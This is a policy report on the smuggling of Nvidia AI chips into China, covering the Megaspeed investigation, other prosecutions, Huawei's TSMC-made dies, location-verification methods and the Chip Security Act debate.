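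The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

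The handover is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and cited the consent of senior Commerce officials. Commerce denies that those officials interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

"Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments. They often buy chips through shell companies and send them through third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them,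 by renting computing power from data centers abroad. These figures cover China as a whole and don't show how much computing power reaches its military.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the six is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. No US charges against Megaspeed had been reported by late November.

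### Other cases and the Southeast Asian routes

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration counted six smuggling investigations that had led to charges against 17 people. Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases of their own. Prosecutions in the three places, apart from the Super Micro case, include:

- **Greg Lui, California.** Prosecutors charged him in autumn 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. He has been arrested but not tried.
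- **Hao Global, United States.** This case ended in a plea deal. Epoch cites the deal for its figure of 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.
- **ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, United States.** Epoch lists about 1,600 H100s for the first and 400 A100s for the second.
- **Three men in Singapore.** The authorities charged them with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million.
- **Nine people in Taiwan.** Prosecutors indicted them in August 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

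Lui's case bears most directly on whether chips reach China's military. An FBI official alleges in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government, but "government" could mean a civilian agency or a state university as easily as the PLA.

The case also shows that a fairly large operation can stay out of public view for two years, so the 2025 cases may be far from complete. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes alleged shipments through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. They were missing from Epoch's list in April 2026. In one transaction, Lui allegedly paid $7.6 million for 27 servers. At that price, the alleged $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server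 holds eight.

In many of these cases, a company outside China buys servers openly, names itself or another permitted company as the user, and sends them on to China. The servers often pass through Southeast Asia, where the data-centre industry is growing fast and companies have many legitimate reasons to order thousands of chips. CNAS expects the largest volumes to come from working cloud companies that keep some of their chips and re-export the rest, because they can show an inspector real customers and buildings.

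Little of this appears in trade records. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is enough money for perhaps 400 or 500 H100s. Epoch's estimate is about a thousand times larger. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low, because it counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, and smugglers have good reason to leave the names off. Even so, most of the chips in the large estimates were either estimated with a model or come from two disputed cases.

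### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, for example by renting servers in Malaysia. Export law mainly governs goods, software and technical information that cross borders, and the rented chips stay where they are. In April 2026, when Epoch published its estimate, such rentals were generally legal if the customer was not under sanctions and the work was not for a prohibited use.

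This distinction is central to much of the Megaspeed case. It may be legal for a Singaporean company to keep chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers, but shipping the same chips to China without a licence is a crime. The customers may get much the same computing power either way. Epoch's figure of 660,000 excludes chips rented abroad, so Chinese companies have access to more computing power than it covers.

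The US government has been trying to close this gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access. BIS's November rule on remote access instead requires a licence for exports to data centres that serve Chinese companies, so it seems not to cover chips those data centres already have.

Renting computing power abroad is probably less useful to the PLA than to Alibaba or ByteDance. A military laboratory would have to put its data on machines in another country, where that country's police and perhaps American intelligence could get at it. The PLA rental contract that WireScreen found was with a Chinese supplier.

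### Taiwanese silicon in Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also obtained a large amount of computing power from TSMC. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC may not make advanced chips for it without a licence. But in October 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had apparently made the dies for another Chinese customer. It stopped supplying that customer and alerted the US government, which opened an investigation. CNAS cites a Reuters report that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more.

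US officials have put the number of dies at more than two million. Each has roughly a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, so two million would equal about 650,000 H100s before losses in assembly. That is as much as Epoch's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled through 2025, and it came from a single screening failure at a factory. The dies may also matter to the military, because many PLA tenders now require domestic technology, and a Huawei processor would normally count as domestic regardless of where its dies were made.

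In January 2025, BIS required chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is restricted unless a trusted company designed it or a trusted packaging company confirms that it is below a set size. The rule makes it less likely that factories will again make restricted dies for Huawei, but Huawei keeps the dies it already has.

### What Nvidia and the AI companies say

Nvidia long played down smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude, argued for stricter controls and described smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and pointed out that its servers are large, heavy and delicate. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia wanted to sell to them.

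The large diversion cases involve crates and invoices, so the size of a server rack is no great obstacle, although Nvidia was right that nobody could hide one on their person at customs. In May 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That same month the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, and within weeks Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. This doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted anything, but it shows that Nvidia took the possibility seriously enough to give up one of its largest customers in the region.

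Nvidia checks some buyers. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site. Epoch still counts those chips as allegedly smuggled, so an inspection at installation is evidently not enough to prevent smuggling.

The accusations against DeepSeek involve the same disagreement. The company says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s, which it could have bought while they were still legal. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get more through shell companies. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had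 seen nothing to substantiate the report and called such smuggling "farfetched".

That word looks less convincing now that Sun has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, because the indictment covers Blackwell chips. So many of these chips are on the Chinese market that DeepSeek could probably have bought some, but its accusers have published no invoice, shipping record or photograph showing that it did. The older claim about H100s and DeepSeek's account of V3 could both be true, since a company can own chips that it did not use for a particular model.

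## Could enforcement be tightened, and would tighter controls backfire?

Tracking exported chips would probably make large-scale smuggling harder, and it would cost very little compared with the value of the trade. It would be less effective at keeping a military laboratory from getting the handful of chips it needs. Critics say tighter controls mainly help Chinese chipmakers. They are partly right, but Beijing's own policy explains much of Nvidia's recent decline in China.

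Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

### How BIS looks for diverted chips

To enforce the controls, BIS uses licence and trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' disclosures of their own violations, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise. Its officers also carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report that the free-market magazine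 Reason quotes in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

The bureau's budget is small for its job. In fiscal year 2025 it had about $191 million to cover every kind of controlled export. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which is about a tenth of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone imported between 2022 and 2025. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges that even the requested budget would not fully close the gap, and also blames outdated technology.

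BIS has few officers in the regions where chips go missing. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspectors can also see only what is in a building on the day they visit.

### Questions from Congress

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar chairs, has pressed Nvidia and the Commerce Department. In April 2025, after investigating DeepSeek, the committee asked Nvidia for information about its sales in China and Southeast Asia. Moolenaar later wrote letters about the H200 sales and Nvidia's alleged help to DeepSeek.

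Other lawmakers have since joined in. On 1 December 2026, House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). They were interested partly in his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency.

At the Senate hearing two days later, Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later learned, he said, that Megaspeed was unwilling to have certain chips in its data centres examined. So he already knew of the investigation when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. An investigation does not prove diversion, but his audience would have wanted to know about it, and he did not mention it.

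According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Timing a signal

Location verification means checking where an exported chip is after its sale. The method that has attracted the most interest is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

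A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent its number, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 500 km. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 320 km away, could answer in a little over 3 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds even if the cable were perfectly straight.

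Bends in cables and delays in network equipment can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can also slow the signal, but can't make it travel faster than light. Even over a radio link, where signals travel 300 km per millisecond, a chip that answers in 5 milliseconds round trip must be within 750 km.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If congestion stretched the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen. The servers therefore have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. An earlier IAPS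 paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), put the cost of setting up a system and running it for several years at under $1 million. The estimates differ widely, but both are small compared with a trade worth billions of dollars.

The method depends on each chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted a key could install it in a machine in Malaysia that responds in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting a key is much harder than faking a GPS position, and GPS signals are also too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

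Pings can't identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's cloud customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its ping responses would look the same either way. This limitation is especially serious for keeping computing power from the PLA, because a military unit could rent the chip remotely, and a location check wouldn't flag a licensed H200 in China, where it is allowed to be.

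A ping also can't locate a chip that has stopped responding, which may be switched off, broken, or in China. Avellar notes that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when prosecutors say the Super Micro servers were repackaged. A lack of response is still useful, because if 2,000 chips in one building stop responding in the same week, BIS knows where to send its officer. But the method would largely fail to locate the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already moved to China, since their owners have no reason to cooperate.

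### Pings or inspectors?

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the report that Tavenner discusses with him. They considered five categories:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to

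An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. For example, Avellar notes that an operator could use AI to fake video footage.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, presumably because somebody has to travel to every inspection, while a server can repeat a ping for almost nothing.

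Testing so many scenarios makes it unlikely that the result depends on one convenient set of assumptions, but it doesn't help if they all leave out something important, such as a smuggler who learns to forge answers to the pings. Feldgoise himself says that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

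Imprecision is a smaller problem. CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell two neighbouring data centres apart, but it should be enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which are well over 1,000 km apart.

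### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Moolenaar supports the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the operator can move things before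 the auditors arrive. That seems right, and Commerce could require such inspections when it writes the detailed rules.

The choice of tracking mechanism probably matters more than the deadline. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, pings and companies' own attestations among the options. If Commerce settled for attestations, the Act would add little to the January 2026 rule, which already relies on written statements from sellers and buyers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that tracking only makes sense if the US government still cares about restricting China's access to chips.

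As of 5 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Scott agreed to attach it and two other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. Until they do, the chip provisions could still change or be removed. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the previous year's defence bill.

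The two companion bills go beyond tracking. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would tighten restrictions on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act and once designed chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according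 to Newsroom America.

Foster's account is one sponsor's recollection of private conversations, but other evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

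The location-tracking software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates where they are using signal delay and other data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although nobody has yet tested it on a large scale against determined smugglers. Nvidia has given no start date for requiring emerging overseas cloud providers to track their chips. The requirement might not cover a trading company that buys servers from a manufacturer and never claims to be a cloud provider.

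### The case that controls backfire

Even a tracking system that worked perfectly might do harm if it drove customers away. Foreign governments and companies may not want to depend on chips that the US government can locate, and Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips soon after Congress took up the idea. If buyers turned to Huawei instead, US companies would lose the sales and the US government would be unable to track the chips those buyers used.

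The Act avoids the most alarming features. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excludes consumer hardware and doesn't require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. A ping reveals only a chip's rough location and none of the data on it. But buyers may be less willing to believe these assurances from a government that has hidden trackers in shipments.

The second part of the argument is that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so losing a large market could eventually weaken the American lead that the controls are meant to protect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that losing all semiconductor sales to China would cost American companies about $77 billion in the first year and cut their research spending by about a quarter. That scenario covers every kind of chip,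 so it greatly overstates the cost of controls on AI chips alone. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt makes a similar case against the new provisions, urging Congress not to harm the AI chip industry.

While advanced AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell elsewhere what it can't sell in China, so the loss is smaller than it looks. The January 2026 rule forbids exporters to delay American orders to supply China, which would be pointless if there were enough chips for everyone. The argument about lost sales would become stronger if demand fell.

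Critics have a stronger case when they say the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and in October he said it was zero. That was an exaggeration, because Nvidia has sold licensed chips there since. Still, Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips order from Huawei, and their money and fault reports help it improve. A stronger Huawei would also give the PLA a supply of chips that Washington couldn't cut off.

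### How much can Huawei make?

A protected market helps Huawei only to the extent that it can make chips to sell there. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours keeping the controls, used more generous assumptions in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), but still estimated that Huawei's output would equal only 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because he expects Nvidia to grow faster.

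Huawei's chips also lag in quality. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that also supports controls, points out that Huawei itself did not plan to have a chip matching the H200 until the end of 2027.

These forecasts are a year old, and China had reportedly planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026. But even if Huawei's output tripled, it would reach only 15% of Nvidia's 2025 output. The controls protect Huawei from competition, but the rules on chipmaking equipment are probably also one reason it can't expand faster.

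The shortage need not affect the PLA much, since even 200,000 chips a year is far more than its units are known to have requested. It mainly affects Chinese companies that want to train leading models.

### Washington's doing or Beijing's?

Huang's figures give a rough idea of how much of the shift the American controls caused. The fall from 95% to 50% happened while Washington was forcing Nvidia to sell weaker chips in China, and before Beijing began its campaign against the H20. American policy probably explains a good part of that fall, although Chinese chips were improving anyway. The rest of the fall came after April 2025. It began with the US licence requirement for the H20, but Washington reversed course in July, and Beijing's pressure on buyers was probably the larger cause from then on.

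The H200 sales were the closest thing to a test of looser controls. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) found in February that the new policy did not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own chips, and Beijing later limited how many H200s companies could buy. Lifting the controls would therefore probably not restore Nvidia's old market share in China. It might slow the shift to domestic chips, because Chinese companies still order Nvidia's chips in large numbers when both governments let them.
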